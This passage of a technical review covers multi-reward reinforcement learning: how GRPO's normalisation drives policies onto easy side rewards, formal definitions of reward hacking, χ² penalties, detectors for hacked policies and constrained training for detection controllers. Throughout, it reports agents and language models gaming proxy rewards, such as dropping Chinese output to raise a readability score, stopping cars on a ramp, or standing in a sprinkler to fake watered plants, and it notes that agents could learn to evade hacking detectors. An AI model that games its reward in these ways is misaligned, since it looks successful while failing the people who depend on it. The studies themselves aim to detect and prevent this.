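Suppose none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are brief. If brevity has weight w, the two brief answers earn w and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so each brief answer has an advantage of

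(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73.

The result is 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.1. A smaller weight shrinks the difference between the rewards, but the division cancels this effect.

The weight does matter once the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one answer is correct but long, two are brief but wrong, and five are long and wrong. With equal weights, the correct answer and the two brief ones each get an advantage of 1.29. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct answer gets 2.62 and the brief ones get −0.13. A small weight on brevity therefore protects correctness only on questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

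Groups without a correct answer are common early in training. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B got 6.8% of the test problems right on a single attempt. If every training problem were that hard, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. The share is higher when difficulty varies around the same average, because the hardest problems produce almost no successes.

The experiments with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit this explanation. The runs failed in every mathematics setting except one of the four, the negative-answer test on the 4B model. Li and colleagues repeated that test on the 1.7B model with several side weights between 0.1 and 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers.

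These failures came more from training than from the reward. In the brevity test with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed 4B model scored 0.28 points per answer, while the model trained on correctness alone would have scored 0.47 under the same weights. The collapsed model could have learned a much higher-scoring policy, but training did not produce it.

The mathematical model gives the same result. When training uses the exact average reward without standardisation, the hard action wins as long as the ratio of the side weight to the main weight is below ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 and η = 0 the ratio can be almost 0.3. With GRPO, however, an early lead decides the outcome. The largest safe ratio was 0.21 from a start that strongly favoured the hard action, and no ratio down to 0.001 was safe from a start that favoured the easy one.

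Removing the division does not by itself prevent collapse. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. It collapsed in the same tests with equal weights, as expected from the theorem, because the easy action still received more reward. Li and colleagues report no Dr. GRPO runs with a small side weight, where leaving out the division should help most.

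### Standardising each reward separately

Two other methods standardise each reward within the group before adding them. They address different problems from the one in the theorem.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardises each reward separately to stop the one that varies most from dominating the others. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The advantage computed from that sum has a correlation of only 0.20 with the less variable reward and 0.98 with the other. If each reward is standardised before they are added, both correlations are 0.71.

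One test of MO-GRPO used translation from English to Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. Its output was not in Chinese for 68.7% of sentences, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after training with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for other languages reduced the figure to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, so fixing the readability reward removed most of the difference between the methods.

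Standardising each reward separately also removes any weight the designer applied beforehand. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 shrinks its standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The designer therefore has to apply weights after standardising. Ichihara and colleagues give every reward equal weight at that stage, and acknowledge that this can be a problem when one goal matters more than another.

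MO-GRPO does not make a hard reward easier to earn. Suppose seven of eight answers are brief and wrong, and one is long and correct. The correctness reward adds 2.65 to the long answer's advantage and the brevity reward subtracts 2.65, leaving zero, so training does not encourage that answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, MO-GRPO reached a pass@4 of 0.151 with the brevity reward on the 1.7B model and 0.148 with the speed reward, far below training on correctness alone. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, and in their calculations MO-GRPO sometimes kept the hard action when the two rewards were compatible enough.

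*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of information that occurs when GRPO standardises the sum of the rewards. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as one that earns a single reward. GDPO standardises each reward separately, adds the weighted results and standardises again across the whole batch. Before that last step, the answer that earns both rewards has an advantage of 1.41.

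Models were trained with either GDPO or GRPO to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, GDPO cut the share of the smallest model's answers that exceeded the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%, while accuracy fell only from 29.8% to 29.4%. With GRPO, accuracy fell to 23.1%.

Under both methods, the model still learned the easier reward first, earning the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model broke the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The 4,000-token limit leaves far more room for a correct solution than the 200 tokens Li and colleagues allowed, which may be why accuracy did not collapse.

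*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods under one fixed reward, an equally weighted sum of scores for accuracy, format and length. With GRPO, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests at the end of training. It includes PPO, an older method that compares each result with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

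| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 137.9 |
| GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 226.1 |
| GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 224.6 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 163.6 |

GRPO and GDPO earned almost the same total reward, although their accuracy differed by 15 points. The reward barely distinguished the two policies, so the training method largely determined which one the designer got. PPO preserved accuracy but learned much less about format and length, so its result doesn't show that it balances rewards well. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to format and length raised GRPO's accuracy only to 45.9%, still below the untrained model's.

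### What carries over to detection controllers

A detection controller often faces the same imbalance between easy and hard rewards. Choosing a light detector saves time and energy on every frame, while the benefit of a heavy one depends on what the frame contains. If the light detector's savings earn more reward than the heavy one's extra detections, any training method that works well will favour the light one.

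The theorem applies less directly because it describes a task with one step, whereas a camera agent's choice can delay many later frames. Its rewards are also all-or-nothing and count equally, while most control agents receive a penalty in proportion to the delay they cause or the energy they use. The side rewards in the experiments were synthetic, and two were loopholes that the researchers planted.

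Whether a small weight keeps its small influence depends on the training method. The gateway agents of Jamshidi and colleagues learn Q-values, which keep each reward term at the size the designer gave it. Many implementations of PPO, however, standardise advantages within each batch, which could give energy savings too much influence when attacks are rare. Suppose a batch of 50 time windows contains no attacks, and the agent leaves its detector off in ten of them. If there are no false alarms, the rewards differ only in energy use. Standardising them gives each of the ten windows an advantage of 2, however small the energy weight is. If only 1% of windows contain attacks, most batches of this size contain none. The remaining batches would then have to outweigh a strong and frequent push towards switching the detector off.

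Early lock-in is less likely when the agent chooses between already trained detectors, because the heavy one works well from the first step. The risk is greater when the detector trains alongside the agent, as in InstaNAS, or when stopping an attack takes several correct actions in a row.

The closest parallel to choosing a detector is a language model choosing whether to answer a question briefly or reason at length. *Thinkless* (2025) reports that standard GRPO made such a model use one mode almost all the time. This happened because GRPO divided the update for the choice of mode by the length of the answer, so choices of the long mode had less influence on training. With this corrected, the model first favoured long reasoning because it was more accurate, and later learned to answer simpler questions briefly.

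When a control agent collapses, a designer can check whether the reward or the training is at fault by scoring a simple fixed policy, such as always using the heavy detector, with the same reward. If the fixed policy scores higher, training has missed a better policy, as it did with the SensorDrop cameras. If the collapsed agent scores higher than every sensible alternative, longer training will not help, and the designer has to change the reward.

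## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder

If a bad policy earns more reward than every sensible one, better training makes the result worse. A larger network, longer training or finer control can each help the agent find the bad policy. The damage depends on which policies the reward ranks differently from the intended goal, and on whether the agent can find them.

### When two rewards disagree

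Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.

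A proxy with the wrong weights can still be unhackable. In an example from the paper, a robot earns one point for each room it cleans, while its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. The proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single room under both the robot's reward and the owner's values. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, but the owner values those two rooms at 2.5 in total, less than the kitchen.

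The camera with three settings shows that a small error is enough. Suppose the right energy weight is 2 percentage points per joule, but the designer sets it to 2.5.

| Policy | Detection | Energy (joules) | Reward at weight 2 | Reward at weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 60% | 1 | 58 | 57.5 |
| Middle | 75% | 6 | 63 | 60 |
| Heavy | 95% | 10 | 75 | 70 |
| Heavy on a quarter of frames, cheap on the rest | 68.75% | 3.25 | 62.25 | 60.63 |

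The three fixed settings rank in the same order under both weights, so the two rewards are unhackable if the agent can choose only among those settings. Adding the mixture makes the rewards hackable, because the mixture scores higher than the middle setting at a weight of 2.5 but lower at 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the agent can make any small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set of policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight those frequencies differently enough to change any ranking, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy,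 or only those that are almost deterministic.

For finite sets of policies, however, the paper's second theorem stated that any reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The condition rules out sets of two policies, for example, where a reward that distinguishes between them must either agree with the original ranking or reverse it.

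For a control agent, the definition is too strict to separate serious errors from trivial ones. An agent trained with the weight of 2.5 would still choose the heavy setting, which is best under both weights, and it would lose only 0.75 points by confusing the middle setting with the mixture. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to find by maximising the proxy.

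*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines hacking as the proxy far exceeding the true reward for some state and action. That would include a proxy that overstates every reward by the same large amount, which is harmless. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition of Skalse and colleagues but applies it to only two policies, the trained one and a reference. This is closer to an operator's question of whether the new agent is worse than the system it replaces.

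### Goals that the reward leaves out

A reward can also omit part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the omitted part when all parts of the goal draw on the same limited resources.

In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and the owner's utility rises with each. A shared constraint means they cannot all rise without limit. The reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent keeps changing the world until the reward reaches its maximum, or comes as close as the constraint allows.

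If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could increase its reward by lowering it further to raise a rewarded attribute.

In a small example, a gateway divides 100 units of processor time among checks for floods, password guessing and data theft. The value of each check is the natural logarithm of its time, so doubling the time always adds the same amount. The owner wants to maximise the sum of all three values, but the reward includes only those for floods and password guessing.

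| Floods | Password guessing | Data theft | Reward | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 5.70 | 9.80 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 5.99 | 10.09 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 7.01 | 10.52 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 7.61 | 9.92 |
| 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 49.95 | 49.95 | 0.1 | 7.82 | 5.52 |

Early changes help the owner because the gateway had been spending too little time on floods. Later changes add almost no reward and do increasing harm. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by 0.02 and the owner's value falls by 2.28.

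Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the owner's loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, as in the example, tend to produce the first condition. The second condition limits what the theorem implies for real detectors, because recall cannot fall below zero. Ignoring data theft can therefore cause unlimited damage only if the thefts themselves can.

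An omitted goal is also safe if it does not compete with the rewarded ones. Server energy in Infer-EDGE does compete with drone energy.

One of the paper's remedies is to stop the agent from changing anything the reward omits. If the gateway must keep 60 units for data theft, the agent can only move from the first row to the second, and any increase in reward also benefits the owner. This is safe but misses the best division, and it requires someone to protect attributes the designer may not have thought of.

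The other remedy is to update the reward as the world changes. At each review, the owner rewards the attributes for which one more unit of resources would add the most value. In the example, these are the checks with the least time. The gateway would improve until all three had equal time, and the owner would then stop it. The guarantee assumes that the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react. Combining both remedies leads to the best division. The agent may then trade only between the most and least valuable uses, while the rest stay fixed.

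### When to stop training

The owner's value in the gateway table rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return fell from an earlier peak.

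This percentage comes from random rewards rather than rewards that engineers write, so it does not estimate the risk for a real detector. The paper's explanation is more general.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward rises fastest in one direction. If the proxy reward's direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

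The stopping rule follows from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true direction could be as large as φ + θ. The true return is certain to rise only while that sum is below 90 degrees. The designer should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin(θ) × the largest possible gain per unit.

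Training stops once the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum when θ is 30 degrees, or below about 17% of its maximum when θ is 10 degrees.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though continuing would often have been better. The guarantee disappears if the designer sets θ too low. Measuring the movement also requires estimates of how often the policy visits each situation, which are noisy and take a lot of computation in a large system. A team with labelled test data can check detection directly during training, without using an angle.

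### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the founding experiment on stronger optimisation of flawed rewards. Earlier work had mostly collected individual cases of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents of different strengths on them, and scored every agent on both the flawed reward and the true one.

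The experiments used four simulated environments. In the first, an agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the second, an agent tightens or relaxes social restrictions during a COVID-19 epidemic. A third agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, and a fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

The main test varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table shows which flaws lowered the true reward and whether the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

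| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Type | Harm | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
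| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine flaws caused harm, and four of those five came with a sudden shift. Only one of the four wrong weights caused harm, compared with three of the four wrong measures and the single error of scope. Nine cases are weak evidence that designers should worry less about weights than about what they measure, and the outcome for a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is.

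Other evidence in the paper also makes the weights look less safe than the table does. Pan and colleagues trained one Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy kept rising. The table lists this flaw as harmless because a larger network did not make it worse. If the training curve also counted, two of the four weights would be harmful. Later in the paper, Pan and colleagues also label some policies as problematic under both of the wrong traffic weights, one of which the table lists as harmless. Those labels compare policies with one another, so they do not necessarily show that harm grows with network size.

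A merging task shows that commute time and speed can differ as measures of traffic, even though they seem almost interchangeable. Cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway, and the agent controls some of them. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

In this invented example, a reward for average speed favours keeping a car stopped. Suppose 20 cars have to travel 2.4 kilometres, and one of them is on a ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. The average speed rises from 24 to 28.5 metres per second, even though the stopped car counts as zero. But if the stopped car arrives after 1,000 seconds, the average journey takes 126 seconds instead of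 100. A camera reward based on average processing speed would have the same flaw if the agent could leave a difficult frame in the queue forever.

In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, so these agents did well on health and the economy. The true reward also penalised the political damage from restrictions that the public could see no reason for.

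In the diabetes case, whether larger networks did better depends on the chosen goal. They reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the perspective of a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. By that standard, the larger networks did worse. Later researchers used the same simulator but treated health as the goal and a reward that prioritises saving money as the flawed proxy.

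Kinds of strength other than size also mattered. When traffic agents could set acceleration more precisely, their proxy reward stayed about the same and their true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic gave the agent better information and slightly lowered its true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy. A reward that worked for a control agent with a small policy network or coarse settings therefore needs new tests after an upgrade. Because four of the shifts were sudden, good results at several smaller sizes do not show that the next size is safe.

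### Why correlation does not protect

Agents can still hack a proxy reward that correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 runs, once for agents early in training and once for trained agents. The correlation was lower after training but still high in most cases, including cases where hacking occurred. Among the examples they tested, only the merging reward based on speed had a negative correlation.

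A correlation describes the situations in the data used to calculate it. Suppose a gateway's staff have always blocked between 0 and 30% of traffic. In their records, large falls in traffic usually mean that the gateway stopped an attack, so a reward for reducing traffic correlates well with the goal. Blocking everything would earn the most reward, but the records contain no example of it, so the correlation is no evidence of what would happen. Training pushes the agent towards high rewards even when they lie far outside the records.

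In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as human driving or the rules that a gateway already follows. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

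This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies and sets a clear threshold for failure. A mediocre agent also counts as acceptable if it does at least as well as the base policy, so a weak base policy makes the test easy to pass.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the correlation holds only where the base policy goes, an agent should be safer when it stays nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For every situation and action, it takes the ratio between the new policy's frequency and the base policy's, subtracts 1, and averages the result over the new policy's behaviour. They prove that

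true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, measured over that policy's behaviour.

As an example, suppose a gateway now cuts off whole groups of addresses in 1% of steps, and a new policy does so in 10%. If everything else stays in proportion, χ² is

0.1 × (0.1/0.01 − 1) + 0.9 × (0.9/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.82.

With r = 0.8, the policy has to raise the proxy by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. If the policy cuts off groups in half of all steps, the required gain rises to 2.95 standard deviations. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the base policy never does.

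In training, the designer subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that the policies reach, because small changes in action can add up. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A camera that sends slightly more frames to a busy server could create a long queue.

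Li and colleagues also replace the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with χ² divergence. KL grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, while χ² uses the full ratio. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common, the logarithm is about 6.9. Li and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough to ignore.

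The table shows the true reward in the five test environments. The tomato grid is a small game in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The χ² row compares situations and actions, which for the language model is equivalent to comparing actions alone.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
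| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

Every agent did much worse than the base policy when trained without a penalty, but better than it with the χ² penalty. In traffic and diabetes, the penalised agents achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic they achieved only 11%, so staying near the base policy can also prevent most of the useful change.

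These results use the best penalty strength for each method. A designer would need to measure the true reward to select that strength this way. The theory suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some true rewards, for example from a labelled sample of a gateway's past decisions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst case directly. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the guaranteed gain is

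r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

For a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations in the gateway example, the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true gain of 0.32, and the new one guarantees 0.39. The new penalty is smaller because part of any change in behaviour raises the proxy, and only the rest can do unforeseen harm. When the correlation r is weak, however, the new method is more conservative. Its penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy gain, which is 0.33 at r = 0.95 and 1.73 at r = 0.5.

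Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all five environments. This is unsurprising, because their method maximises worst-case return. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that the method is useful.

A version of their method suits weighted sums particularly well. It assumes the true reward is a sum of known measures with unknown weights, and finds the weights that would be worst for the current policy. A designer can read those weights to see, for instance, that a gateway agent would do badly if false alarms mattered more than expected. If the goal includes a measure missing from the sum, this version does not protect against a policy that neglects it.

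### Recognising a hacked policy

Pan and colleagues also asked whether an operator could recognise a bad policy without seeing its true reward. In their test, called Polynomaly, a detector gets one trusted policy with acceptable performance and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled those policies by their true rewards and removed the ambiguous ones.

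The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. Two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, quantify each difference. The detectors then take the average or the range of these values over a run.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%.

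| Task | Policies | Problematic | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, limited scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

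Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The best detector differed between tasks, so an operator without true rewards would not know which one to use. The samples are also very small. The epidemic task has 42 pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking a single pair differently changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

Difference from a trusted policy is an imperfect sign of harm because a much better policy would also differ from it. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector of such differences to the training objective, but warn that the agent would then learn to evade it.

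In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments with five learning algorithms. The system reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 training episodes labelled by three experts. The researchers labelled the other 13,091 episodes by agreement between the detectors, which they acknowledge is circular, and left those episodes out of the performance figures. One passage also describes all 2,156 expert-labelled episodes as free of hacking, but recall can only be measured if some episodes contain hacking.

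Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, so they work only where that objective can be measured. Others check for unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high scores or interference with the code that computes the reward.

As with rare attacks, the precision would be lower if hacking were less common in use than in the labelled episodes. If one in five labelled episodes contained hacking but only one in 100 did in use, only about 13% of the same system's alerts in use would be correct.

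*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), the published version, presents the method as a stress test of the score. The test makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from gains that exploit a weakness, such as a preference for a certain format or a bug in simulated physics. It also checks that each change preserves meaning. Akter and colleagues report the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning as the earlier version, on the same number of labelled episodes, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

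A designer could apply the idea to a camera reward based on confidence. Slightly changing a video's brightness or compression leaves the same vehicles in view, so if the reward rose sharply, an agent could exploit it by choosing those settings. Digitally removing half the vehicles should change the detection score, so if the reward stayed the same, it would be measuring something else. These tests do not need a trained agent, but they can only find weaknesses that someone thought to test for.

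## Rewards and constraints that protect detection

In a weighted sum, an agent can make up for missed detections by saving enough time or energy. Designers can limit that exchange by training under a constraint, restricting the agent's choices, or rewarding savings only when detection succeeds. These methods give different guarantees:

| Method | Guarantee when it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
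| Constrained training | Average recall reaches a set minimum | Training swings between extremes, or the limit covers the wrong measure |
| Virtual queue | Average energy use stays within a budget over a long run | Single frames or whole hours can still go badly |
| Hard limit on actions | The agent never uses a forbidden setting | The permitted settings detect too little |
| Priority ordering | The agent saves energy only among options that detect well enough | Small losses add up over many steps |
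| Set of policies | The owner sees the available trade-offs before choosing | Errors in testing make a poor policy look acceptable |
| Gated reward | Savings earn nothing when detection fails | A lazy policy is right often enough to win |

### Training under a recall limit

Constrained reinforcement learning optimises one quantity while keeping others within limits. A camera's owner might want the lowest energy use E, in joules per frame, that keeps recall D at 80% or more. Training usually handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that the program adjusts as training proceeds. The agent maximises

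−E + λ(D − 80),

and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(80 − D)).

The multiplier λ rises while recall is too low and falls while recall is higher than necessary. The step size η sets how quickly λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

The camera with three settings illustrates the update. Its light setting detects 60% of objects using 1 joule per frame, and its heavy setting detects 95% using 10 joules. The heavy setting gives a higher reward than the light one when λ is above 9/35, or about 0.26, and the middle setting never gives the highest reward. This example assumes that η is 0.01 and that the agent finds the best setting before each update.

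| Update | λ before | Setting | Recall | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cheap | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Cheap | 60% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Heavy | 95% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Cheap | 60% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | Heavy | 95% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | Heavy | 95% | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.15 | Cheap | 60% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.35 | Heavy | 95% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.20 | Cheap | 60% | 0.40 |

The ninth update brings λ back to 0.40, so updates 3 to 9 repeat forever. In each cycle the agent uses the heavy setting four times and the light one three times, for an average recall of exactly 80%. But a team that stops training and installs the current policy gets a recall of either 60% or 95%, because each policy in the cycle uses only one setting. A policy that can choose between the settings at random could meet the limit by using the heavy one on 4/7 of frames.

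Real training usually changes a policy more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. If λ reacts too slowly, the policy breaks the limit in the meantime. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) updates the multiplier on a slower timescale than the policy, which gives the policy time to adapt.

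Another remedy comes from control engineering. The basic multiplier update only adds up past violations. PID methods also use the current violation and how fast it is changing, so the multiplier can respond before a large error has built up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances, treats the PID and basic updates as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

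A designer can set several limits at once, each with its own multiplier. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (2026) does this for an agent that picks one of 12 ways to run a robot's model. It divides each violation by the size of the limit, so a 10% overrun has the same effect on its multiplier whatever unit the limit uses.

A gateway needs more than one limit. Flagging everything would meet any minimum recall, so the designer must also limit the false-positive rate. Average recall over all attacks can be high even if the detector never recognises one class. If no setting can meet a limit, its multiplier keeps rising. With a limit of 97%, the best camera setting would still fall two points short, so λ would rise by 0.02 at every update until energy had little effect on the reward.

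The program also needs a value for recall, which a live system cannot calculate without labels. Using confidence in the constraint instead has the same faults as a confidence reward. A designer can enforce the limit on labelled data before deployment, but the guarantee then covers only conditions like those in the data.

### Two tests of constrained training

Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, compared a constrained agent with the best possible policy. Their agents decide whether each computing task runs on a nearby server or in the cloud, rather than controlling detectors, and different classes of task have different latency limits. The researchers kept the simulated systems small enough to find the best policy exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step.

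In the smallest system, a late critical task costs the operator 10 and a late analytics task costs 2. An agent trained with a reward that penalises both equally protects the wrong tasks. Across the four systems, even an agent that learned perfectly from such a reward would have a cost 65% to 118% above the lowest possible.

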